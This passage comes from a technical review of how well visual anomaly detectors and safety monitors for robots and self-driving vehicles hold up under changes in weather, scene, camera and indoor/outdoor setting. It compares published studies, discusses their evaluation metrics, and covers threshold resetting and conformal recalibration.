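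New kinds of anomaly can also appear while the scene stays the same, for example if people start leaving scooters in the corridor. The main risk is then that the detector misses them, especially if it learned from labelled examples of other obstacles.

Finally, the sensor can change. Fitting a different lens or mounting the camera 20 centimetres lower alters every image, even though nothing in the building has moved.

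The ideal test would change the weather, the place or the camera one at a time. Most published tests change two or three together, which makes it hard to tell which change made a detector perform worse.

### Bad weather on roads

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests road-anomaly detectors built on Cityscapes, which has no bad weather. The test set, ComsAmy, has 468 photographs from the internet, 250 taken in clear weather and 218 in conditions such as rain, snow, fog, sandstorms and darkness. The table shows three existing detectors and an improved version of one of them.

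| Detector | AUPRC, clear | AUPRC, bad weather | FPR95, clear | FPR95, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.9% | 19.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4% | 21.3% | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4% | 49.7% | 43.6% | 61.4% |
| RPL with DiffEEL | 72.5% | 54.7% | 32.9% | 47.3% |

Maximum softmax uses the segmentation network's lack of confidence as its anomaly score. PEBAL and RPL add training on street images with pasted-in objects. In bad weather, AUPRC fell by 14 to 19 percentage points for all three methods.

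The weather may not explain the whole fall, because the two groups of photographs show different places and objects. RPL's FPR95 was 3.7% on LostAndFound images, whose streets resemble those in Cityscapes, but 43.6% on ComsAmy's photographs even in clear weather. The new scenes and objects may therefore have hurt performance more than the weather did.

DiffEEL, the researchers' own method, adds more varied training objects and changes the anomaly score and the training procedure. In bad weather, it reversed about a third of RPL's loss in AUPRC and four-fifths of its rise in FPR95. It also helped in clear weather, where AUPRC rose by more, so the AUPRC gap between clear and bad weather widened from 16 to 18 points.

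The new training objects account for much of the improvement. An image generator produced 25,051 of the 44,500 objects, and the rest came from an existing collection. On all of ComsAmy, these objects alone raised RPL's AUPRC from 59.4% to 63.9%, and the other changes brought it to 66.1%. The team pasted the objects into ordinary Cityscapes scenes, so the training data had a greater variety of objects but still no bad weather.

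In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 10,230 street images in six kinds of weather, with objects such as horses and sofas on or near the road. They selected 1,200 of the images and used them to test RPL and three other detectors without retraining them.

Bad weather had little effect on this test set. Averaged over the six kinds of scene, it lowered each detector's average precision by 1.3 to 1.8 points and raised FPR95 by 0.6 to 1.7 points. (The paper's introduction gives a larger rise in FPR95, from 7.8% to 11.0%, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

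RPL lost 16 points of AUPRC on ComsAmy but only 1.5 on ClimaOoD. One likely reason is that ClimaOoD uses test images chosen for their clear labels, which would tend to exclude objects hidden by heavy snow or spray. Its generated objects may also carry traces of the generator that make them stand out in any weather. ComsAmy's real photographs are a better guide to how far performance can fall, although they can't isolate the effect of weather.

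Training on ClimaOoD lowered FPR95 in 14 of 16 combinations of detector and existing benchmark. For RPL on the RoadAnomaly images, it fell from 17.8% to 14.3%. But these benchmarks show mostly clear weather, so the results don't measure how much performance the extra data would recover in rain or snow. A smaller experiment suggests that variety helps. With training sets of equal size, RPL's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21 was 7.2% with the original data, 6.9% with generated city streets in clear weather, and 6.0% with all kinds of weather and scene.

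A cleaner test is to add weather to images without changing anything else. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, added three densities of artificial fog to LostAndFound. One detector, U3HS, had an FPR95 of 26% without fog, 45% in the lightest fog and 41% in the densest. Another, P2F, stayed between 15% and 18%, and its average precision rose slightly. A detector can therefore cope with fog, but a good score on clear images doesn't show that it will.

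### Natural terrain

Wet leaves or evening light can change the colour of harmless off-road ground. In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020) therefore combined colour images with depth and surface normals, which give the direction each patch of ground faces. The detector learned what normal terrain looks like from the robot's own experience, and reached an AUROC above 95% on data from varied outdoor conditions.

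Adding shape is sensible because a rock has the same shape at noon and at dusk. It should help less when the harmless change alters shape, as when a robot trained on short grass enters a meadow. The AUROC does not measure whether one threshold would work in all conditions, and the study did not cover a move indoors.

### A comparison from fixed surveillance cameras

The most systematic recent test of detectors in new places, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026), used surveillance video rather than footage from vehicles. Its four datasets are Ped1 and Ped2, which show pedestrian walkways; Avenue, from a campus; and ShanghaiTech, which covers several campus scenes. The anomalies include bicycles on a walkway and people running.

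The detector embeds each frame with a pretrained network and measures the embedding's distance from the five nearest nominal embeddings. Rashidi built it on each dataset in turn and tested it on all four. The nominal and anomalous test frames always came from the same dataset, so a uniform rise in scores would not have lowered AUROC. These results are for DINOv2, one of the four pretrained networks.

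| Tested on | Built on Ped1 | Built on Ped2 | Built on Avenue | Built on ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped1 | **0.688** | 0.484 | 0.462 | 0.540 |
| Ped2 | 0.564 | **0.901** | 0.570 | 0.714 |
| Avenue | 0.436 | 0.391 | **0.625** | 0.486 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.498 | **0.686** |

The score of 0.901 is the best single result. DINOv2 averaged 0.725 when the detector stayed on the same dataset and 0.490, about chance level, when it moved to another. The other three networks also averaged about 0.5 when moved to another dataset. Replacing the nearest-neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance made almost no difference in a further test on three of the datasets.

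With the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, the typical detector would raise about 32,500 false alarms an hour on a new dataset at ten frames a second. An hour has 36,000 frames at that rate, so flagging 90% of them at random would do equally well. Without a change of dataset, the typical detector would still raise about 26,400 false alarms an hour. These counts treat every flagged frame as a separate alarm, so an operator would receive fewer distinct alerts.

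Rashidi's conclusion that the strongest network transfers worst has weak support, because the four averages across datasets all lie between 0.490 and 0.511. DINOv2 has the largest drop mainly because its starting score was the highest.

The variety of the training data may matter more. In the DINOv2 results, detectors built on ShanghaiTech averaged 0.58 on the other three datasets, while those built on Ped2 averaged 0.41. Four datasets are too few to establish this, but the difference fits the idea that a detector trained on a single view learns the background.

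That weakness should also affect a vehicle whose detector uses one embedding for the whole image, where a new wall or road surface can change the embedding more than a small obstacle does. The audit also shows that a detector's ranking can fail completely in a new place, and no choice of threshold can correct that.

The collapse may not be the same size for vehicles. A fixed camera records one background for hours, while a vehicle's training drives cover thousands of views, which should give its detector a broader model of nominal conditions. The surveillance datasets also defined "anomaly" differently, whereas a crate in a vehicle's path is a hazard in any building. Rashidi's detector scored each frame on its own, while a vehicle can use laser data and several views of an approaching object. However, a vehicle has to deal with motion blur and changing viewpoints, which a fixed camera mostly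 avoids.

### Pretrained vision models on new roads

On roads, most tests of image-level monitors have measured whether the monitor detects a change, not whether the change matters. Schmidt and colleagues used the internal features of U3HS, trained on Cityscapes, to detect changes that affect a whole image. The AUROC was 0.999 for snow, fog, rain and night in ACDC, a set of real bad-weather images, and 0.998 for Indian roads. It was also 0.999 for A2D2, another set of street scenes that the researchers describe as only a minor change from Cityscapes.

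A threshold set on Cityscapes would therefore flag nearly every A2D2 image. The team didn't measure how well the segmentation networks handled A2D2, so some of those alarms may be justified. The monitor's near-perfect AUROC doesn't show whether they are, because it would be the same even if every alarm were false.

The team measured how artificial fog affected the segmentation networks. The table shows P2F's overlap with the correct labels, averaged over all classes, next to the monitor's AUROC for detecting the fog.

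| Fog density | Monitor's AUROC | P2F's overlap with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.678 | 75.8% |
| 0.010 | 0.872 | 73.6% |
| 0.020 | 0.985 | 68.5% |

Among the foggy conditions, the monitor detected fog more reliably as the fog did more harm. The reported correlation is strong, but it is based on three fog densities. Any score that rises steadily with fog would produce a similar result, even if it contains no information about the network's errors.

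Keser and colleagues took more care to separate the effect of weather from the effects of camera and place. For their ACDC test, they included that dataset's clear-weather images in the nominal training data, so the training data covered the same cameras and roads. The monitor that missed 35% of the rainy images missed only 8% of the fog, 4% of the snow and 2% of the night images at the same threshold. The near-perfect AUROC in the other study may therefore be partly due to the new cameras and places. However, the two studies used different detectors, so this comparison can't show how much the cameras and places contributed.

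In their test on Indian roads, the monitor, built on Cityscapes, classified practically every image as unfamiliar, but its familiarity score still helped identify the images that segmentation networks handled better. For one network, the mean overlap with the labels rose from 43.6% on all images to 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Two other networks showed similar gains.

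The score was therefore of some use in predicting errors even in a new country. But a car that used the original threshold would hardly drive at all, and rejecting all but the best quarter of the images gains only six points. The test measured labelling accuracy, so it can't show whether the rejected images were the ones that would have caused accidents.

A pretrained model also doesn't remove the need for nominal data from the new place. When de Martino and colleagues applied their DINOv2 road detector to railways, they retrained its classifier and prototypes on railway images.

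### Vision-language models and hazards

A vision-language model connects images with text, so a designer can describe a hazard in words instead of relying on the detector to flag whatever is unfamiliar. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such model, CLIP, to reduce false alarms on harmless background such as sky and trees. The detector compares parts of the image with text embeddings for 19 known classes, and a good match lowers the anomaly score.

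The researchers reduced average FPR95 over three sets of road images from 9.3% with their starting detector to 5.7%. Nearly all of this improvement came from RoadAnomaly21, where FPR95 fell from 14.6% to 3.5%. On LostAndFound, it rose from 4.4% to 8.4%, although AUPRC improved from 46% to 70%. Text can evidently help a detector cope with harmless variety, but not on every road. The researchers set the weights for combining the scores by hand, using several datasets, and those weights may not suit a new place.

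A text-based hazard score can change with the weather too. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, gave CLIP six descriptions of hazards, such as a cyclist in the lane, and five of safe scenes, such as a clear road. The hazard score was

Λ = (best match with a hazard) − (best match with a safe scene),

and a positive score counted as hazardous. Richards then altered 2,000 road images in seven ways, each at five strengths, and counted how often the verdict changed.

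| Alteration | Safe became hazardous | Hazardous became safe | All changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.8% | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| Low light | 3.4% | 12.0% | 15.4% |
| Motion blur | 4.2% | 20.1% | 24.2% |
| Part of the image covered | 15.3% | 2.5% | 17.8% |

Low light and blur mostly made CLIP drop hazard verdicts, whereas a detector that flags everything new would add them. For a vehicle, this is the more dangerous error because a real hazard, such as a cyclist at dusk, can go unflagged. The figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because the reference was CLIP's verdict on the unaltered image, not a human label.

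Richards also compared how far each image's embedding moved with how much its hazard score changed. The rank correlation was only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for covered images, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Distance from familiar images is therefore a weak guide to whether a scene has become more or less hazardous, at least as measured by CLIP.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores hazards more directly, by estimating whether the vehicle's trajectory is unsafe. Without further training, the vision-language models Qwen and Cosmos recognised about 5% and 39% of unsafe cases in new CARLA scenarios. The paper's method trains a small scorer on each model's internal features, then calibrates the scores separately for safe and unsafe examples, giving more weight to scenes similar to the current one. This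 raised the figures to 90% and 88%.

The full method also cut the false-alarm rate by 44 percentage points for Qwen and 55 for Cosmos, compared with a version that lacked the learned score. That simpler version must have flagged at least 55% of safe cases with Cosmos, so calibration alone kept recall high only by raising too many false alarms to be practical. The full method's results are the clearest sign among these studies that a monitor can learn to distinguish danger from novelty, but the method needs labelled unsafe examples and was tested in only one simulator. The paper also reports that differences between the calibration and test scenarios affected its results, and that neighbouring video frames violate the assumption behind the conformal guarantee.

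## Has any detector been shown to transfer between indoors and outdoors?

Several teams have run monitors both indoors and outdoors, but none of the results examined here comes from a test that moved a detector unchanged between the two settings and counted both its false alarms and its missed detections. Moving a robot from one setting to the other changes the light, textures, distances and often the speed at once.

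### Four meanings of "works indoors and outdoors"

A claim that a detector works in both settings can rest on four different procedures:

- Separate training: developers build one detector from indoor data and another from outdoor data.
- Joint training: they build a single detector from both kinds of data.
- Retuning: they build the detector in one setting, then adjust it with data from the other, for example by resetting the threshold.
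- Unchanged transfer: they build the detector in one setting and use it in the other with the same network and threshold.

The only way to learn how a detector trained in corridors performs outdoors is to test it there unchanged. Training a separate detector on outdoor data shows only that the method can be rebuilt for a new setting.

A table of results for each pairing of training and test environment can distinguish these claims. Suppose the corridor robot also patrols the paths around its building, with the same camera and the same crates as hazards. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of nominal frames that raise a false alarm, then the share of anomalous frames that the detector misses.

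| Detector built on | Tested indoors (false alarms / misses) | Tested outdoors (false alarms / misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor data | 2% / 15% | 70% / 5% |
| Outdoor data | 0% / 85% | 3% / 20% |
| Both | 3% / 25% | 4% / 30% |
| Indoor data, threshold reset outdoors | – | 3% / 75% |
| Outdoor data, threshold reset indoors | 2% / 30% | – |

A team that trains separate detectors for indoors and outdoors reports only the results 2% / 15% and 3% / 20%, which look fine. When a detector is transferred unchanged, the results are 70% / 5% and 0% / 85%, and the detector is useless in both cases.

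Every cell needs both nominal and anomalous data. A tester who used only anomalous frames would measure 95% recall for the indoor detector outdoors and could conclude that it transfers. The outdoor detector would seem perfect indoors if tested only on nominal frames, because it never raises a false alarm. In this example, a new threshold makes the outdoor detector usable indoors but does not fix the indoor detector outdoors.

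The vehicle, camera and hazard types should also stay the same. Otherwise the table has the same problem as the comparison between the simulated car and the rover, where too many things changed at once.

### Patel's two monitors

*Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2018) presents two monitors, with results from an indoor robot and from road recordings. One checks whether the steering command suits the camera image, and the other checks whether the vehicle then moves as commanded.

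The steering monitor is a neural network that predicts a steering command from an image x. For any steering command u, it computes an energy D(u, x), the mean squared error between u and the predicted command, so unsuitable commands have higher energy than suitable ones.

Recordings of good driving contain no unsuitable commands to learn from. Patel and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the generator G, to produce contrasting commands from the image and some random noise z. The two networks have opposing losses:

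L_D = D(u, x) + max(0, m − D(G(z), x))

L_G = D(G(z), x)

Minimising L_D lowers the energy of the recorded command and raises the energy of the generated one until it reaches the margin m. Minimising L_G trains the generator to produce commands with low energy, which are harder to distinguish from good ones. For example, if m is 1, a recorded command with energy 0.1 and a generated one with energy 0.3 give L_D = 0.1 + (1 − 0.3) = 0.8. If the generated command's energy rises to 1, L_D falls to 0.1. The vehicle does not need the generator after training.

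While the vehicle drives, the monitor computes the energy of many evenly spaced steering commands for the current image and finds the one with the lowest energy, u*. Its anomaly score is

|u − u*|,

where u is now the controller's command. If the corridor robot reaches a bend where u* is 0.20 and the controller commands 0, the score is 0.20.

This in effect checks the controller's steering against that of a second network. It should detect a controller that drives straight on at a bend but, like an ensemble, would miss mistakes that both networks make.

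The motion monitor works the other way round, from the command to the next image:

1. From the last four images, a network predicts the next image once for each of 15 possible steering commands.
2. The monitor compares each prediction with the image that the camera then records. The measure is (1 − SSIM) / 2, where SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches and equals 1 for identical images.
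3. The command behind the closest prediction is an estimate of what the vehicle really did. If it differs too much from the command the vehicle received, the monitor raises an alarm. It checks several frames before confirming a fault.

If the corridor robot receives a command to turn right but slides straight ahead on a wet floor, the new image should best match the prediction for driving straight.

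Consecutive video frames are so alike that a network could get a good score by repeating the current image, whatever the steering. The loss for the first stage of training discourages this:

L = 0.1E − SSIM(predicted, next) + 0.5 × SSIM(predicted, current),

where E is the average prediction error inside the network. The last term penalises predictions that resemble the current image. A second stage trains the network against another one that tries to distinguish predicted images from real ones, which reduces blur.

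### What Patel and colleagues tested

The indoor data came from a wheeled robot that a person drove along a corridor with changing light and obstacles. The outdoor data came from Udacity's real road recordings (not the Udacity simulator), which show highways and residential streets in clear daytime weather.

Patel and colleagues trained separate networks for the two datasets. The 15 steering commands ran from −0.24 to 0.28 indoors, spaced about 0.04 apart, and from −0.52 to 0.56 on the roads, spaced about 0.08 apart. These ranges alone would make it hard to use the indoor motion monitor unchanged on roads. If the correct command on a road were 0.50, the monitor's closest command would be 0.28. That gap of 0.22 is more than 40% of the monitor's range and could well trigger an alarm on a correct turn. The same command value may also turn a small robot and a car by different amounts.

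The team staged two anomalies, both in the corridor. In one, a person overrode the controller and kept the robot going straight where it had to turn right. In the other, the person steered left where the robot had to go straight. The robot hit a wall in both cases.

The team used each staged run for both monitors. To imitate a faulty controller, they gave the steering monitor the person's bad commands as if the controller had issued them. To imitate a faulty vehicle, they paired the controller's correct commands with the images recorded while the robot followed the person's bad commands. In the example plots, the gap between the command and the best match grew large as the robot went wrong.

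The published evidence consists of such examples. The paper reports no recall, false-alarm rate or comparison with another detector. The robot carried a laser scanner, so a rule that stops it when a wall is too close would have been an obvious baseline.

The paper gives examples of both nominal and anomalous driving for the indoor detector. Its road examples show only nominal driving, in which the lowest-energy command was close to the driver's real one. The paper therefore only partly supports training a separate detector for each setting, and neither detector was tried in the other's setting. These criticisms apply to the 2018 paper. The team later published a journal article, *Learning-Based Real-Time Process-Aware Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2020).

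### Road detectors shown indoor images

*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) moved a detector unchanged between indoor and outdoor settings, but to study a question other than transfer. The detector computes a saliency map for the steering network, and this map mostly excludes clouds and shop signs. An autoencoder then reconstructs the map, and the detector flags the image as novel if the SSIM between the map and its reconstruction is low.

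Chen and colleagues trained the detector on the Udacity road images and tested it on 500 held-out road images and 500 images from a model car on an indoor track. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the roads and almost 0 for the track, and the detector flagged all 500 indoor images. They report comparable results when training on the indoor track and testing on the roads.

Flagging every indoor image is a perfect score for novelty detection, but in a test of transfer it could equally be a false-alarm rate of 100%, because the images showed ordinary driving. The alarms were probably justified, since a steering network trained on roads is unlikely to handle a model track. However, the study explicitly did not try to establish whether the steering was right.

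The same team compared five detectors on three datasets in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2020). Four were an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, each tested with and without saliency maps. The fifth, the team's own, is a network that estimates the steering error |y − p(x)|, where p(x) is the steering network's output and y is the correct angle. All five used thresholds based on the highest 1% of scores in training. The table shows how many of the five flagged the images from the other dataset.

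| Built on | Tested on | Flagged every image | Flagged some | Flagged none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity roads | Indoor track | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Comma.ai roads | Indoor track | 4 | 1 (5% of images) | 0 |
| Indoor track | Udacity roads | 3 | 1 (39% of images) | 1 |
| Indoor track | Comma.ai roads | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Udacity roads | Comma.ai roads | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Comma.ai roads | Udacity roads | 5 | 0 | 0 |

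When transferred between indoors and outdoors, the detectors flagged every image in 13 of 20 cases, compared with 8 of 10 between the two road datasets. A change of road dataset therefore triggered them at least as often as a change between indoors and outdoors, which suggests that they were responding to the dataset as a whole, including its camera and viewpoint.

The plain autoencoder trained on Udacity flagged none of the indoor images. Chen and colleagues explain that the indoor scenes were so visually simple that the autoencoder reconstructed them with less error than its own training images.

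A low false-alarm rate indoors is not enough to show that an outdoor detector has transferred, because the detector may also miss hazards. Suppose a street scene typically has an error of 0.04, the alarm threshold is 0.07, and a bare corridor has an error of 0.01. A crate in the corridor could raise the error to 0.03 without triggering the alarm. The detector would raise almost no alarms indoors, even for hazards. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 might work, but that would mean retuning the detector.

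The 2020 comparison had no labelled hazards in the new setting, so it could not measure missed detections. All three datasets include recorded steering angles, however. The table would be more useful if it reported the steering network's error relative to those angles, separately for the images each detector flagged and those it did not flag.

### One model trained on both settings

The best evidence for joint training comes from *IVOA* (introspective vision for obstacle avoidance; Rabiee and Biswas, 2019). Its monitor predicts where a stereo obstacle detector is about to be wrong. The monitor learns from labelled errors, so it predicts failures rather than detecting unusual images.

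The researchers generated the labels automatically. A wheeled robot carried a stereo pair of cameras and a Kinect, a depth sensor whose readings they treated as the truth. They compared the two systems' readings at each point on a grid in front of the robot. If the stereo system detected free space and the Kinect detected an obstacle, they labelled the matching image patch a missed obstacle. They labelled the reverse a false obstacle. When the systems agreed, the label was either correct obstacle or correct free space. A network then learned to predict the label from the patch alone, so it could also be used on robots without a Kinect.

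The recordings cover more than 1.4 kilometres and yielded about 6 million patches. They come from several buildings with different carpets and tiles, and from wet and dry asphalt, concrete and tile outdoors. Rabiee and Biswas trained one model on all of this data and tested it separately indoors and outdoors. They report that it caught a significant portion of the failures in both settings and identified their type correctly.

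Accuracy averaged across the four classes was about 90% on the whole test set. It rose above 96% after discarding the 30% of patches on which the model was least certain, as measured by dropout. A moving robot still has to treat each uncertain patch as safe or unsafe, and if it brakes for all of them it may hardly move.

The training and test data came from different driving sessions, so neighbouring frames could not appear in both. But both sets included every type of terrain, so the test does not show how the model copes with an unfamiliar surface, let alone an unfamiliar setting. The researchers could have tested transfer between settings by training the model on the indoor sessions and testing it on the outdoor ones, or the reverse.

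"Outdoors" also had a restricted meaning. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the team could collect outdoor labels only when there was not much sun. The test set therefore leaves out the bright light and hard shadows that distinguish a sunny street from a corridor. (The robot was under joystick control throughout, and the team processed the recordings afterwards, so no warning affected its driving.)

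In a later paper, *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) do not claim that such a monitor transfers unchanged. They state that the error predictor is itself prone to errors on inputs unlike its training data. Their remedy amounts to joint training with a growing dataset, because it involves gathering training data in every environment where the robots work, for example by fitting a few robots in a fleet with expensive laser scanners.

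### Robots that learn on site

Another approach is to accept that the detector will raise an alarm in a new place and limit the disruption it causes. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar images. Their robot relied on a neural network in familiar surroundings, where it drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline. In unfamiliar surroundings, it reverted to the baseline and collected images for further training.

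The corridor robot, for example, might drive at 1.5 m/s in known buildings and 1 m/s elsewhere. If the detector then flagged every frame on an outdoor path, a 300-metre patrol would take 300 seconds instead of 200. That delay is much smaller than the one for the CARLA car, which stopped permanently at its first alarm.

The approach works only if the cautious baseline is safe in the new place and the detector recognises that the place is new. Chen and colleagues describe the original test vehicle as a model race car trained to drive through a hallway, and the plain autoencoder in their comparison follows the same method. That autoencoder raised no alarm when it was moved from busy roads to a plain indoor track, so a robot with such a detector would have kept driving at full speed using the output of a network trained on roads.

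Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, also from 2017, adds that the system can start with no training and gradually learn more types of environment. This counts as retuning because the detector changes after it arrives in the new environment.

More recent work has made on-site learning much faster. *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) trains a network from scratch to estimate which ground a robot can cross. A person drives the robot around, and the network learns from how well the robot keeps to its commanded speed. Less than five minutes of training is enough because the network uses image features from a large pretrained model.

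The deployments were in forests, parks and grasslands. Success in a corridor would be another example of separate training, because the robot would learn the corridor from scratch. Still, the result makes transfer without retraining less important in practice, since a detector that needs five minutes of local data may be good enough for a robot that stays in one building. It is less useful for a delivery robot that crosses a lobby, a pavement and a car park in one trip.

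The studies fall short of unchanged transfer in different ways:

| Study | Procedure | Missing for a test of unchanged transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 2018 | Separate training | A swap between settings, and anomalies on the road |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 and 2020 | Unchanged detector, scored on novelty only | Labelled hazards or steering errors in the new setting |
| Rabiee and Biswas, 2019 | Joint training | A model trained in only one setting |
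| Richter and Roy, 2017 | Retuning | A detector that stays fixed after the move |
| Mattamala and colleagues, 2024 | Separate training for each place | A fixed model and an indoor deployment |

The monitors from 2025 and 2026 described earlier have not been shown to transfer between indoors and outdoors. Isaku and colleagues worked with an office robot, Keser and colleagues with road images, and Claridge and colleagues with a desert rover. Rashidi's 2026 audit has the right design, but its cameras were fixed. Repeating it with one robot on both indoor and outdoor routes would answer the question directly.

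### Which differences should matter most

None of these experiments separates the effects of texture, light, distance and speed, so what follows is mostly reasoning, with test results where they exist.

Texture probably matters most for detectors based on reconstruction. A detector trained in plain corridors should raise false alarms among leaves, gravel and parked cars, while one trained on busy streets should miss hazards in a plain corridor. The autoencoder that raised no alarms supports the second prediction, although it was not tested with a hazard.

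Lighting may matter as much. Office lighting is usually a few hundred lux, while direct sun can reach about 100,000 lux. A camera's automatic exposure can adjust for average brightness, but not for a path that is half in glare and half in deep shade. Reflections and glare were one of the two main causes of stereo errors in the introspective-vision tests, even without strong sun.

A change in light doesn't always raise the anomaly score. When Chen and colleagues brightened road images step by step, the steering error grew but the autoencoders' scores did not reflect it. The score from their own error-predicting network did rise. A detector could therefore become less reliable in sunshine without raising more alarms.

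Distance should matter most for monitors that use stereo depth. The depth error of a stereo pair is roughly

δZ ≈ Z² × δd / (f × B),

where Z is the distance, δd the matching error in pixels, f the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras. With δd = 0.5, f = 500 and B = 12 centimetres, the error is about 3 centimetres at 2 metres but 3.3 metres at 20 metres. An error predictor trained only in corridors would have little experience of the errors that dominate in an open car park.

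Speed should particularly affect monitors that predict the next image. At ten frames a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between images, 14 times as far as the corridor robot. A motion monitor trained on the robot would predict too little change on the road. All 15 of its predictions could then be poor, and even the closest one might provide little information about the steering.

Scores based on the vehicle's own motion might transfer better than scores based on images. Mattamala and colleagues judge the ground by half the squared difference between commanded and actual velocity. If a robot is commanded to drive at 1 m/s and moves at 0.6 m/s in the same direction, the score is 0.08 on both carpet and grass, in any light. The score in normal driving may still differ, because wheels normally slip more on wet grass than on carpet, so a threshold set in a carpeted corridor could cause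 false alarms on a lawn. A simple experiment could test this by recording the same robot on both surfaces and applying one threshold to both recordings.

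## Can a detector be adapted to a new place without learning to ignore hazards?

Developers can adapt a detector to a new place, but recordings of ordinary local driving only help them reduce false alarms. They also need examples of hazards from that place to test whether the adapted detector still responds to them. Adaptation methods differ in how much of the detector they change.

| Option | Data needed | What changes |
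|---|---|---|
| Resetting the threshold | Local nominal frames | Only the level at which the alarm fires |
| Retraining | Many more local nominal frames | The scores and the threshold |
| Adding known anomalies | Nominal frames and some labelled anomalies | The scores, mainly for similar anomalies |
| Learning while driving | A stream of local data and some signal of what is safe | The scores, repeatedly |

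### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold takes a few minutes and leaves the network unchanged. The robot patrols the new building, records its nominal scores, and sets the threshold from them by the same rule as before.

Suppose the corridor robot's nominal scores average 1.0 in the old building and 3.0 in the new one, where its autoencoder reconstructs a patterned carpet poorly. With a crate in view, scores average 2.5 in both buildings. The crate raises the score on the old building's plain tiles but lowers it on the carpet by hiding part of the pattern. The table assumes that all scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the threshold is the nominal mean plus three standard deviations.

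| | Threshold | Nominal frames with a false alarm | Crate frames with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old building | 1.9 | 0.1% | 98% |
| New building, old threshold | 1.9 | Almost 100% | 98% |
| New building, new threshold | 3.9 | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

Resetting the threshold nearly eliminates the false alarms, but the detector then misses the hazards. No other threshold would work either. At 2.5, for example, the detector would catch half of the crate frames but also flag 95% of the empty corridor. AUROC falls from almost 1 to 0.12 because the score now usually ranks hazards below the background, and recalibration cannot fix that. After the reset, a designer with only nominal frames from the new building would see a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and might well conclude that the detector works.

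Raising the alarm threshold can make a detector miss many more hazards, even when it stays in the same place. In tests of *DeepGuard* (2021), an autoencoder-based monitor for simulated self-driving cars, raising the threshold to target a 1% false-alarm rate instead of 5% removed practically all alarms, both true and false.

### Conformal guarantees in a new place

A conformal detector ranks each new frame's score among the calibration scores, and its limit on false alarms holds only if the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames. When the detector is calibrated on 99 frames from the old building, practically every nominal frame in the new building scores above all 99 and gets a p-value of 0.01. A detector designed for at most 1% false alarms then raises an alarm on almost every frame.

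Recalibrating with 99 nominal frames from the new building restores the limit for later frames recorded there under the same conditions. The robot should collect these frames throughout the building and at different times of day, because 99 consecutive frames cover only ten seconds in one corridor. But recalibration does not help the detector flag the crate. About 95% of the local calibration scores are above the crate's score of 2.5, so the crate gets a p-value of about 0.95 and is rated less anomalous than most frames of the empty corridor.

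*Uncertainty-Aware Real-Time Visual Anomaly Detection With Conformal Prediction in Dynamic Indoor Environments* combines an autoencoder with conformal prediction on a real robot in university hallways. The autoencoder learns the usual appearance of the hallways, and the detector checks the autoencoder's embeddings for deviations. The system ran in real time on limited hardware. The researchers attribute the system's ability to adapt to changes to extensive tuning of the model's settings. Although tuning can improve the score, it cannot make frames from different hallways exchangeable, so the robot would still need local calibration data in a new building.

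Some monitors recalibrate at every step instead. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, tested this on a simulated small racing car in a hallway. Their monitor predicts how close the car will come to a wall in the next five steps, subtracts an allowance for prediction error, and raises an alarm if the result is below 30 centimetres. The allowance depends on a number δₜ that the monitor updates by

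δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the accepted share of errors (10%), γ is 0.005, and eₜ is 1 if the car came closer to the wall than the allowance covered and 0 otherwise. Each such error lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which enlarges the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is wrong. Over T steps, the share of errors can exceed 10% by at most 21/T, however much the data change. That is about 11 percentage points after 200 steps and one point after 2,100.

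This limit applies to the average over time, so the errors can still cluster at sharp corners. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. The simulation provides the car's true distance from the wall five steps later, but a robot with a camera-based detector usually has no similar way to check whether a frame contained a hazard.

The team tested the monitor with laser faults. They also tested it on a simulated race track with more traffic than in training. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

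| Condition | Fixed calibration | Recalibration at every step | Recalibration and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 21 laser rays missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Noise in the laser data | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Up to five other cars instead of one | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

When rays were missing, continuous recalibration kept the error rate within the theoretical limits, but recall stayed at 56%. A monitor can therefore meet its guarantee and still miss nearly half of what it should catch. Retraining helped because it improved the predictions themselves.

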